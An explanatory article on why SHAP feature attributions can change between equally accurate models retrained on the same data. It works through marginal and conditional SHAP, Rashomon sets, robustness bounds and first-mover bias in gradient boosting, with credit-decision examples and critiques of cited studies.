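# Why an explanation of one trained model may not hold for another trained on the same data

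## What does a SHAP value describe?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. It splits a single prediction into a sum of numbers, one for each input feature, and each number is called that feature's attribution. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP explanations are post-hoc, meaning they are computed after the model has been trained.

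A lender might use a model to score loan applications and refuse an applicant whose largest attribution is for income, so the refusal letter gives income as the main reason. If the lender retrains the model on the same data with a different random seed, the new model may be just as accurate and lead to the same refusal, but with the largest attribution now for the debt-to-income ratio. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) open *The Attribution Impossibility* with an example using these two features, and point out that the lender's notice to the applicant under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act would also change. In their lending simulation with 25 retrained models, 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants had a top reason that depended on the model.

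Whether one of the two letters must be wrong depends on what the attribution describes.

### A trained model and its siblings

A trained model is a function $f$ that takes a list of feature values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number, such as a risk score. Training produces $f$ from the data, some settings and a random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. In a neural network, the seed determines the initial weights. Gradient-boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it, and the seed determines which rows and columns go into each tree. When Caraker and colleagues switched off that subsampling in XGBoost, a widely used implementation, all 50 of their seeds gave identical feature rankings.

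Sibling models come from the same algorithm and the same data, and differ only in seed or minor settings. They belong to a larger group, the many good models that can fit one data set, which statisticians noticed well before SHAP existed. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the standard checks but give different pictures of how the inputs relate to the outcome. Breiman called this "Rashomon", after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. He also insisted that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains that an analyst with many equally good models cannot tell which of them generated the data.

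Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the idea into a definition. Choose a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a loss $L$ that measures error, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set is then

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f, Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}}, Z) + \epsilon \},$$

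where $Z$ is a randomly drawn case. If the reference is the best model in the class, the set holds every model whose expected error is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Siblings of similar accuracy fall inside it for a suitable $\epsilon$. The set is usually much wider than the siblings, though, because it also includes good models that the training procedure would never return.

### The Shapley formula

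For a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $d$ features, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(f, x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $S$ runs over the subsets that leave out $i$. The coalition value $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ have known values.

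The formula can be understood as a procedure that reveals the applicant's features one at a time, in some order. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected output when it is revealed. This credit can depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all $d!$ orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Two features can be added in only two orders. Suppose a model's average predicted probability of default is 0.20. Knowing the applicant's income alone moves it to 0.30, knowing the debt ratio alone moves it to 0.40, and knowing both moves it to 0.44. Income adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.04 when it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.07. The debt ratio adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.14 when it comes second, so its attribution is 0.17. The two attributions sum to 0.24, the difference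 between this applicant's 0.44 and the average of 0.20. Attributions always sum to this difference, $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$.

### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to decide what "only the features in $S$ are known" means. Marginal SHAP fills in the absent features without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\bigl[ f(x_S, Z_{\bar S}) \bigr],$$

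where $x_S$ are the known values and $Z_{\bar S}$ are values for the remaining features from a randomly drawn row of data. Conditional SHAP fills them in with values that are likely given the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \bigr].$$

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To find the value of knowing only the payment history, marginal SHAP keeps "good", copies savings and loan size from rows of a background data set, runs the model on each combination and averages the outputs. Conditional SHAP would copy only savings and loan sizes that are typical of people with a good payment history.

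Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that marginal and conditional SHAP values are equal when the features are independent of one another, but generally differ otherwise. Many papers call marginal SHAP "interventional" and conditional SHAP "observational". The word "interventional" can mislead because the intervention is on the model's input, not on the world. Sarpong and Commey therefore distinguish attribution from causal effect. A large attribution for income does not show that a raise would make the applicant more likely to repay.

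Marginal SHAP can run the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as a very high income paired with the tax bill of a very low one. Conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the model does not use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality without body mass index, and conditional SHAP still gave body mass index an attribution because it is correlated with features in the model. They argue that the right version depends on the application. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, then suggested simplifying the computation by assuming that features are independent, which in practice produces the marginal version.

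### The linear case

For a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, marginal SHAP reduces to

$$\phi_j(f, x) = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mu_j),$$

coefficient times the distance of the feature from its mean $\mu_j$. Before anyone reveals feature $j$, it contributes $\beta_j \mu_j$ on average; afterwards it contributes $\beta_j x_j$. The difference is the same whatever else is known, so averaging over orders changes nothing. (Lundberg and Lee's version of this result gives the starting value as $b$, which is right only when the feature terms average to zero, as they do for centred features. In general the starting value is the output at the means.)

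Take a lender with the risk score

$$f(x) = -0.2 + 0.04 \times \text{debt ratio} - 0.02 \times \text{income},$$

with the debt ratio in per cent and income in thousands. The means are 30 and 50, which give a score of 0, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.5. An applicant with a debt ratio of 45 and an income of 35 scores 0.9. The debt ratio's attribution is $0.04 \times (45 - 30) = 0.6$ and income's is $-0.02 \times (35 - 50) = 0.3$, so the debt ratio is the main reason for refusal.

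Now suppose retraining returns $1.4 + 0.02 \times \text{debt ratio} - 0.04 \times \text{income}$. The score at the means is again 0 and the applicant again scores 0.9, but the attributions are now 0.3 for the debt ratio and 0.6 for income. Both sets of attributions are correct, but they describe different functions.

Conditional SHAP has no such simple form, because knowing one feature's value can change the expected values of the others. Chen and colleagues use the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the point (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features of mean zero and variance one. Marginal SHAP gives 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations are. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$ and $x_1$ is independent of both, the conditional values are 1, $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. At $\rho = 0.9$ these are 1, 2.45 and 2.55, so the correlated features share credit almost evenly. The conditional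 values still depend on the coefficients, and so on the particular $f$ being explained.

### From single predictions to a ranking

People often want to know which features matter to a model overall, and not only for one applicant. The usual summary, which Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, write out, is the mean absolute SHAP value over $n$ reference cases:

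$$I_j(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \bigl| \phi_j(f, x^{(m)}) \bigr|.$$

Sorting the features by $I_j$ gives the usual ranking. $I_j$ averages absolute values because positive and negative attributions cancel. In a linear model, the mean of $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$ over the population is zero for every feature, however large its coefficient. A feature with attributions of +0.6, −0.3 and −0.3 for three applicants has a signed mean of 0 and a mean absolute value of 0.4.

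Papers call the attribution for a single input "local" and the summary over many inputs "global". A global ranking covers many applicants but still describes only one model.

### What the guarantees cover

Every term in the Shapley formula depends on $f$ through $v$. The theorem that made SHAP attractive is also stated for a given $f$. Lundberg and Lee showed that, once $f$ and a way of filling in absent features are fixed, exactly one additive attribution has three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions add up to the prediction. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if a feature's added contribution in a model $f'$ is at least as large as in $f$ for every subset of the other features, its attribution in $f'$ is also at least as large.

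Consistency compares any two functions, however they were obtained, and requires the attributions to follow the difference between them. It does not guarantee that explanations will stay the same after retraining, though the name may suggest that. In the lending example, the debt ratio's coefficient fell from 0.04 to 0.02, so for this applicant the ratio added less to the score whichever other features were known. Consistency therefore rules out a larger attribution for it in the second model. An explanation that stayed the same while the coefficients changed would have misdescribed at least one of the models.

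Caraker and colleagues note that SHAP's guarantees are conditional on a fixed model. This property can be called model locality. An explanation describes one fitted model, and claiming that it also holds for another model trained on the same data requires separate evidence. Model locality applies to global rankings as much as to attributions for a single applicant, so "local" here does not mean explaining one input.

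### Other reasons why two explanations can differ

Retraining variation is the change in an explanation that comes from training the model again. It is easily confused with explainer variation, which occurs even when the model stays the same. Exact Shapley values need $v(S)$ for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so general-purpose SHAP software samples subsets and background rows. Hwang and colleagues show a case from German credit data in which a neural network rejects an applicant with high confidence. One SHAP run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while a second run on the same network and applicant ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

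Hwang and colleagues separate the two sources of variation by using one seed for training and another for the explainer, then varying one while holding the other fixed. Retraining caused more variation on their smaller data sets and the explainer caused more on their larger ones, with some exceptions. Taking more samples reduces the variation from the explainer, but the variation from retraining would remain even if every Shapley value were exact.

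Explanation methods can also give conflicting results for the same prediction from the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had often run into this. LIME fits a small linear model around the input and computes a different quantity from SHAP, so a mismatch between the two is no evidence that retraining would change the model.

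### How to measure agreement

Most studies of retraining compare feature rankings as well as the distance between two sets of attributions, because a small distance can hide a change in which features rank highest. If income and debt ratio have attributions of 0.31 and 0.30 in one model and 0.30 and 0.31 in the next, the distance is tiny, but the stated main reason has changed. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, the distances almost never exceeded a randomised reference level, but the top three features often changed.

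Suppose one model ranks five features in the order income, debt ratio, credit history, loan size, and employment. Another model trained on the same data ranks them in the order debt ratio, income, loan size, credit history, and employment.

- Top-k overlap is the fraction of the $k$ most important features that two explanations share. Krishna and colleagues call it feature agreement. For $k = 3$ the two models share income and debt ratio, so the overlap is 2/3. For $k = 2$ it is 1, even though the leading feature differs, because the measure ignores order.
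- Rank correlation compares the complete orderings. Spearman's version is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Four features here have moved by one place each, which gives $1 - 6 \times 4 / (5 \times 24) = 0.8$.
- The flip rate concerns two given features and many siblings: it is the share of pairs of sibling models that rank the two features in opposite orders. If 14 of 20 siblings put income above debt ratio and 6 do the reverse, then $14 \times 6 = 84$ of the 190 pairs disagree, a flip rate of 44%.

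The refusal letter in this example would give a different main reason even though the rank correlation is 0.8. When a decision depends on which of two features comes first, the flip rate is the more direct measure. With many siblings, its maximum is one half, at which point either feature is equally likely to come first.

Caraker and colleagues calculate flip rates in two ways, so their published figures are not all directly comparable. In some experiments they report the share of pairs of models that disagree. In others, including their survey of public data sets, they report the share of models in the minority, which would be 6 out of 20, or 30%, in the example above. Both rates approach one half for a coin toss, but below that the minority share is lower. For example, a minority share of 10% corresponds to about 18% of pairs disagreeing.

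## Why can equally accurate models receive different explanations?

Marginal and conditional SHAP depend only on a model's outputs, so two models trained on the same data can receive different attributions only if their outputs differ for some inputs. Their test errors can still match, either because they make different errors on ordinary cases but have the same average error, or because they differ only on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. Both can happen with just two correlated features.

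### Three models of one target

Take two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. The target is $x_1 + x_2$ plus independent noise. Model A predicts $2x_1$, model B predicts $2x_2$ and model C predicts $x_1 + x_2$.

C is the best possible model. A's output differs from C's by $x_1 - x_2$, which adds

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(x_1 - x_2)^2\bigr] = 1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$$

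to the mean squared error. B adds the same amount. If the noise has variance 1, C explains 79% of the variance in the target, and A and B each explain 75%. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer A to B.

At the input (1, 1) all three models predict 2. Each model's average output is 0, so the two attributions must sum to 2. With two features the Shapley formula reduces to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr],$$

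and $\phi_2$ follows by exchanging the features.

For model A, knowing $x_1 = 1$ fixes the output at 2, so $v(\{1\}) = 2$. If only $x_2 = 1$ is known, marginal SHAP draws $x_1$ from all the data, where its mean is 0, so $v(\{2\}) = 0$. The attributions are $\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 0) = 2$ and $\phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 2) = 0$.

Conditional SHAP draws $x_1$ only from cases with $x_2 = 1$, where its mean is 0.9. That gives $v(\{2\}) = 1.8$, so $\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 1.8) = 1.1$ and $\phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.8 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 2) = 0.9$. The same steps give the other rows:

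| Model | Version of SHAP | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | Attributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: $2x_1$ | marginal | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| A: $2x_1$ | conditional | 2 | 1.8 | (1.1, 0.9) |
| B: $2x_2$ | marginal | 0 | 2 | (0, 2) |
| B: $2x_2$ | conditional | 1.8 | 2 | (0.9, 1.1) |
| C: $x_1 + x_2$ | marginal | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| C: $x_1 + x_2$ | conditional | 1.9 | 1.9 | (1, 1) |

With enough data, one could tell that C is better than A and B, but the order of the features can change with a much smaller loss of accuracy. The models $1.2x_1 + 0.8x_2$ and $0.8x_1 + 1.2x_2$ have errors only 0.008 above C's, and their marginal attributions at (1, 1) are (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2).

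### Siblings that differ on realistic inputs

A and B agree at (1, 1) but not at most other realistic inputs. At (1.2, 0.8), an ordinary input for this data, A predicts 2.4 and B predicts 1.6. A's predictions are too high when $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, and B's when $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$. Over the whole population, the root mean square difference between their predictions is 0.89, but their overall errors are equal.

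The attributions at (1, 1) depend on these other inputs because $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are averages over them. Two models can therefore give an applicant the same score and still receive different explanations for it. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), found a related effect in 200 small neural networks that differed only in their random seeds. The best 3% had validation accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%. At some inputs, these networks predicted nearly the same probability, but their gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each feature, pointed in very different directions.

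Brunet and colleagues also showed why correlation makes this worse in linear models. The Rashomon set of a linear regression is an ellipsoid of coefficients around the best fit, and the range of values a coefficient can take widens as its feature's covariance with another grows. In the example, changing C's coefficients to $1 + a$ and $1 + b$ adds $a^2 + b^2 + 1.8ab$ to the error. With a tolerance of 0.2, the coefficient of $x_1$ can lie between −0.03 and 2.03. If the features were independent, the same tolerance would allow only 0.55 to 1.45. The wider range includes negative values, so a feature that raises an applicant's risk score under one good model may lower it under another.

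Even models that make the same decisions can receive different explanations, because a yes-or-no decision doesn't show the score behind it. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) shows how to turn any binary classifier into another that gives every input the same label but has arbitrarily different gradients everywhere outside a thin region around the decision boundary. The fact that two models agree on labels is therefore only weak evidence that their explanations agree.

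Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared five models' SHAP values on 24 data sets, using only cases where the models predicted the same label. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5. However, the models each used a different algorithm; four were tree-based and one was logistic regression. The mean correlation was 0.68 between tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression.

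In a separate test, Thackshanaramana B compared XGBoost models that differed only in seed, found a correlation of exactly 1, and took this as proof that training randomness explains none of the disagreement. A likelier explanation is that changing the seed did not change the models, because XGBoost does no subsampling by default.

### Siblings that differ only on unrealistic inputs

If the correlation in the example is raised to 1, so that $x_1 = x_2$ in every case, A, B and C return the same output for every input that can occur, and no amount of data from this population could distinguish them. Conditional SHAP then gives all three models (1, 1). Marginal SHAP still gives (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), because it also runs the models on inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

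Real features are seldom exact copies of each other, but marginal SHAP also builds unrealistic inputs at lower correlations. At a correlation of 0.9, about 16% of the inputs it builds around $x_1 = 1$ have $x_2$ below −1, compared with about 1 in 150,000 real cases with $x_1 = 1$. Training data contain almost no such cases, so a model's output for them has almost no effect on its measured error.

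Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, construct a model whose output is 1 inside a rectangle that contains no data and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a sibling model's output is the original model's output plus this one's, and 20% of cases have a value of $x_2$ within the rectangle's range. For a real case whose $x_1$ is within the rectangle's range, the sibling's marginal attribution is 0.1 higher for $x_1$ and 0.1 lower for $x_2$, although the two models agree on every case that can occur. Decision trees could easily differ in this way, since they assign values even to regions of the input space without data.

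The attributions can also change much more than the predictions do. In another of Miroshnikov and colleagues' examples, each feature equals the same underlying quantity plus its own small noise term. If each noise term has a standard deviation of 0.01, adding $10(x_1 - x_2)$ to model C typically changes its predictions by about 0.14. At (1, 1) the prediction stays at 2, but the marginal attributions go from (1, 1) to (11, −9).

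In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) deliberately built two models that made similar predictions but received different explanations. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The overall marginal SHAP value for sex was zero in the fine-tuned network, while conditional SHAP explained both networks similarly. An auditor who relied on marginal SHAP would have concluded that sex no longer affected the network's decisions, although those decisions had hardly changed.

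### How far can the attributions move?

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, put limits on how much an explanation can change when one model replaces another. They assume that every output lies between $-B$ and $B$. Choose any region $\mathcal{X}'$ of the input space and let $Q$ be the probability that an input with filled-in features falls inside it. Their Lemma 4 bounds the change in a coalition value:

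$$|v_f(S) - v_{f'}(S)| \le Q \cdot \max_{\mathcal{X}'} |f - f'| + (1 - Q) \cdot 2B.$$

The proof splits the average into two parts. Inside the region, the models differ by at most their largest gap there. Outside it, two outputs between $-B$ and $B$ can differ by at most $2B$. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.)

Suppose two risk models return probabilities that differ by at most 0.02 on realistic inputs, and 70% of the filled-in inputs are realistic. With $B = 1$, the bound is $0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 2 = 0.614$. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so replacing the 2 with 1 tightens the bound to 0.314. In both cases, almost all of the bound comes from the unrealistic inputs.

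Lemmas 5 and 6 follow from choosing a region that contains every filled-in input, so that $Q = 1$ and the second term disappears. For conditional SHAP, this region is the set $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs that can occur, and the bound is the models' largest gap on $\mathcal{X}$ (Lemma 5). Marginal SHAP can create filled-in inputs outside $\mathcal{X}$, so its bound is the models' largest gap anywhere (Lemma 6).

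Theorem 2 carries this over to the attributions. Write $\Delta$ for the largest gap that applies. Each attribution is a weighted average of differences between two coalition values, and each of those values can move by at most $\Delta$. One attribution can therefore move by at most $2\Delta$, and for $d$ features

$$\lVert \phi(f, x) - \phi(f', x) \rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,\Delta.$$

If the two risk models have ten features, the distance between their conditional attributions is at most $2\sqrt{10} \times 0.02 \approx 0.13$. The difference between two features' attributions is a weighted average of differences between coalition values, so it can change by at most 0.04 from one model to the other. If one feature's attribution exceeds another's by more than 0.04 in the first model, the two features rank in the same order in the second, but smaller differences may be reversed.

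### Weak and strong implementation invariance

An attribution method is implementation invariant if models that compute the same function always receive the same attributions. Lin and colleagues call this property weak if it covers only models whose outputs are equal at every conceivable input, and strong if it also covers models whose outputs are equal only on inputs that can occur. Marginal SHAP has only the weak property, and conditional SHAP has both.

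Some widely used software lacks even the weak property. TreeSHAP is a fast algorithm for tree models, and its "path-dependent" version handles absent features by weighting each branch by the share of training cases that went down it. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) shows two trees that compute the same function but receive different path-dependent values. This version also can't substitute for conditional SHAP. When Frye and colleagues tested TreeSHAP on survey data about drug use, its values roughly followed the marginal ones, with extra weight on the most predictive feature.

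Strong invariance is desirable only while the population stays the same. Two models that agree on current applicants may disagree on future ones, and conditional SHAP computed on current data cannot reveal this disagreement. If a future applicant has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, A predicts 2 and B predicts −2.

### A test with varying correlation

Lin and colleagues tested the bounds on a logistic version of models A and B. They used four normally distributed features, with only $x_1$ and $x_2$ correlated. One classifier had the coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and the other had (0, 5, 3, 1). At a correlation of 1, the classifiers agree on all possible data. As the theorem predicts, their conditional Shapley values were almost identical, while their marginal values could differ greatly. At lower correlations, the classifiers disagreed more often on realistic inputs, and the advantage of conditional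 SHAP shrank. Lin and colleagues set the coefficients by hand, so the test confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how often retraining produces such a pair.

Theorem 2 explains only the result at a correlation of exactly 1. At any lower correlation, a normal distribution gives every combination of values some probability, however small, so $\mathcal{X}$ is the whole space and the bounds for marginal and conditional SHAP are the same. For these cases, Lin and colleagues use Lemma 4 with a region around $x_1 = x_2$ where the classifiers nearly agree and most realistic inputs lie. They describe their bounds as conservative.

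An average is more informative here than a largest gap. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the root-mean-square change in conditional Shapley values over the population never exceeds the root-mean-square change in predictions. In the example with correlation 0.9, replacing A with B changes the predictions by 0.89, the conditional attributions by 0.69, and the marginal attributions by 2.83. They also show that with some kinds of dependence between features, the change in marginal attributions can exceed any fixed multiple of the change in predictions.

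### Does conditional SHAP solve the problem?

These results seem to support using conditional SHAP, which Frye and colleagues recommend. It removes every difference that comes from unrealistic inputs, but those that come from realistic inputs remain and can be enough to change the ranking.

For a linear model $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), the two marginal attributions differ by $\beta_1 - \beta_2$, and the two conditional attributions differ by $(1 - \rho)(\beta_1 - \beta_2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the conditional difference is one tenth of the marginal difference and has the same sign. A letter based on model A would therefore still give $x_1$ as the main reason, and one based on model B would give $x_2$. The global ranking also differs between the models. The mean absolute conditional values are 1.00 for $x_1$ and 0.72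 for $x_2$ under A, and the reverse under B.

Caraker and colleagues extend their impossibility theorem for feature rankings to conditional SHAP when two features have equal effects and symmetric causal positions. In the example, swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves the data distribution unchanged and turns A into B, so if one feature ranks higher in a good model, the other ranks higher in an equally good model. If the effects differ enough, the ranking can be the same across good models.

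Caraker and colleagues' experiments do not make clear how large that difference must be. At a correlation of 0.9, one of their tables shows a flip rate of 40% when the coefficients differ by 0.5, but another shows no flips once they differ by 0.2. The theorem does not depend on these experiments, which used the "interventional" mode of the shap software package. That mode computes marginal SHAP, so the experiments do not test the conditional version. The researchers caution that this mode is not a definitive test of conditional attribution.

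Conditional SHAP is also hard to compute. With many features or continuous values, few if any rows of data match the known values exactly, so there is little data for filling in the absent ones. Frye and colleagues propose training either a generative model to fill in the absent features or a model that predicts the coalition values directly. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that the model predicting coalition values is harder to train than the model it is supposed to explain. It would also have its own random seed, which would add a new source of explainer variation. Chen and colleagues found that, even for a linear model and features with a known normal distribution, sampled estimates converged more slowly as the correlation rose, which is when the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP matters most.

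For a lender, the most serious objection to conditional SHAP is that it credits features the model doesn't use. Under model A, $x_2$ gets 0.9 of the 2 points, yet an applicant who lowered $x_2$ to its mean would still score 2. Chen and colleagues tested the use of attributions to advise applicants on which features to change, using loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them with their means, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from marginal SHAP than when it came from conditional SHAP.

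Their second experiment favoured conditional SHAP. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a sparse linear model and ranked the genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. A sparse model tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others, and conditional SHAP gives the omitted genes some credit.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls the conditional approach fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective and prefers the marginal one. Frye and colleagues see an advantage in the credit that conditional values give to unused features, because it exposes a model that has stopped using sex directly but still infers it from other features. They also show that as a model approaches the true relationship between features and outcome, its conditional values increasingly describe how well each feature predicts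 the outcome. Conditional values therefore partly describe the data, which siblings share, and this helps explain why they change less between siblings. For the same reason, a lender explaining what its own model did cannot rely on this stability.

Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which fills in features as marginal SHAP does but discards the resulting inputs that fall outside a realistic region. Suppose this region contains all inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by less than 1, which covers 97.5% of the data at a correlation of 0.9. ManifoldShap then gives $x_1$ a credit of about 1.28 and $x_2$ about 0.72 for model A, and the reverse for model B. The feature each model doesn't use still gets some credit, and the feature with more credit still changes when B replaces A.

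## How does training choose between correlated features?

The models $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ were not trained. Many models in between predict almost equally well, and which one a lender gets depends on the learning algorithm.

### Fitting what is left over

Gradient boosting fits each small tree to the residuals, the errors left by the trees before it. The algorithm multiplies each tree's output by a learning rate $\eta$, often around 0.1, so most of the error remains for later trees to correct. At each split, it picks the feature and threshold with the largest gain, or reduction in error. When two features carry nearly the same information, a tiny difference in gain determines which one it picks.

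Caraker and colleagues call the result first-mover bias. They hypothesize that a first split on feature A removes part of the signal that A shares with a correlated feature B. Both features become less useful to the next tree, but A keeps a slight advantage. Over hundreds or thousands of trees, this advantage concentrates the splits, and therefore the attributions, on A. If another model trained on the same data happened to start with B, the attributions would favor B instead. They support this hypothesis with a short derivation and an experiment.

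The derivation replaces trees with straight lines. The target is A plus noise, and A and B have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Each step fits the residual with a single feature and adds $\eta$ times the fit to the model. The gain of a feature is then its squared covariance with the residual. If the first step uses A, the residual is $(1-\eta)A$ plus noise, and the gains at the second step are

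$$G_A = (1-\eta)^2, \qquad G_B = \rho^2 (1-\eta)^2.$$

A's gain is larger by a factor of $1/\rho^2$, or 1.23 at a correlation of 0.9, so the second step uses A again.

But the gains before the first step, 1 and $\rho^2$, had the same ratio. A has the larger gain at the second step because the target depends only on A, and it would have had the larger gain whichever feature went first. Starting with B would even have increased the ratio of A's gain to B's, to 1.29 at a learning rate of 0.1.

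A fairer test gives the two features equal effects, as in the earlier target of $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, with a correlation of 0.9. Both features then have a true covariance of 1.9 with the target. Suppose that in a particular sample the covariances are 1.92 and 1.88, a typical gap for about 125 rows. With a learning rate of 0.1, linear boosting uses $x_1$ for the first three steps. If the coefficients so far are $b_1$ and $b_2$, the covariance of $x_1$ with the residual exceeds that of $x_2$ by

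$$0.04 - (1 - \rho)(b_1 - b_2) = 0.04 - 0.1\,(b_1 - b_2).$$

Every step on $x_1$ therefore makes $x_2$ relatively more useful. Once the coefficient of $x_1$ exceeds that of $x_2$ by more than 0.4, the next step goes to $x_2$. The coefficients settle at 1.2 and 0.8. Correlation has turned a 2% gap between the covariances into a 50% gap between the coefficients, but going first did not increase the final coefficient of $x_1$.

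Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that linear boosting alternates between features with equal effects, so that no concentration arises. They suggest that three properties of real trees change this:

- Splits at a threshold have gains that do not alternate as cleanly.
- In a deeper tree, the feature at the root affects which features are useful further down.
- Column subsampling hides some features from each tree, so one feature can get ahead by chance.

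The first property is doubtful as an explanation by itself, because fitting a split on $x_1$ lowers the gain from repeating that split by more than it lowers the gain from the matching split on $x_2$, just as in the linear case. By the formula, this correction is proportional to $1 - \rho$, so noise can hide it when the correlation is very high. A chance lead could therefore last, although the weak correction would not make it grow.

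### Does the concentration grow with more trees?

To test whether concentration grows with the number of trees, Caraker and colleagues simulated a group of five features with a correlation of 0.9 and equal true importance. They measured concentration by the largest feature's share of the group's total importance, which would be 0.2 if the features shared credit evenly. Over 50 repetitions, the share rose steadily as they added trees to a single model. It stayed flat when they divided the same total number of trees among several independently trained models and averaged the importances.

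The rise is evidence that trees behave differently from the idealised linear example, where the leading feature's share of the coefficients falls during training, from 100% after three steps to 60% at the end.

The evidence about the cause is weaker. The measure records how far ahead the leading feature is, not whether the model used that feature first. The comparison with independent models also changes two things at once. Each independent model has fewer trees than the single sequence, and averaging the models cancels leads that fall on different features, even if every model strongly favors one feature. A more direct test would force the first tree to use a chosen feature and check whether that feature ends up ahead.

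### The idealised split counts

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues turn the mechanism into a formula for the number of splits each feature receives. The argument for two features and $T$ trees has three steps:

1. Each feature starts with a signal of variance 1.
2. Once the first tree has used $x_j$, only the part of $x_k$ that $x_j$ cannot predict is still available. For normally distributed features this is $x_k - \rho x_j$, which has variance $1 - \rho^2$.
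3. The trees choose between the features in proportion to these signals, 1 to $1 - \rho^2$.

Dividing each signal by their sum, $2 - \rho^2$, and multiplying by the number of trees gives

$$n_j = \frac{T}{2 - \rho^2}, \qquad n_k = \frac{(1 - \rho^2)\,T}{2 - \rho^2}.$$

With 100 trees and a correlation of 0.9, the first feature gets about 84 splits and the other about 16. The ratio between the two counts is $1/(1-\rho^2) = 5.26$, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. To get from splits to attributions, Caraker and colleagues assume that a feature's attribution is proportional to its number of splits, with the same constant for every feature in a model.

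The second step is weak because it removes the shared signal from $x_k$ but leaves $x_j$ with its full signal, although the first tree has just fitted part of it. The formula also fixes the first feature's share at 84% for any number of trees, but in the experiment the leading feature's share rose with the number of trees. Caraker and colleagues apply the same counts to larger groups, but the counts cannot all hold when each tree has only one split. In a group of five, one feature with 84 splits and four with 16 each would require 148 splits from 100 trees.

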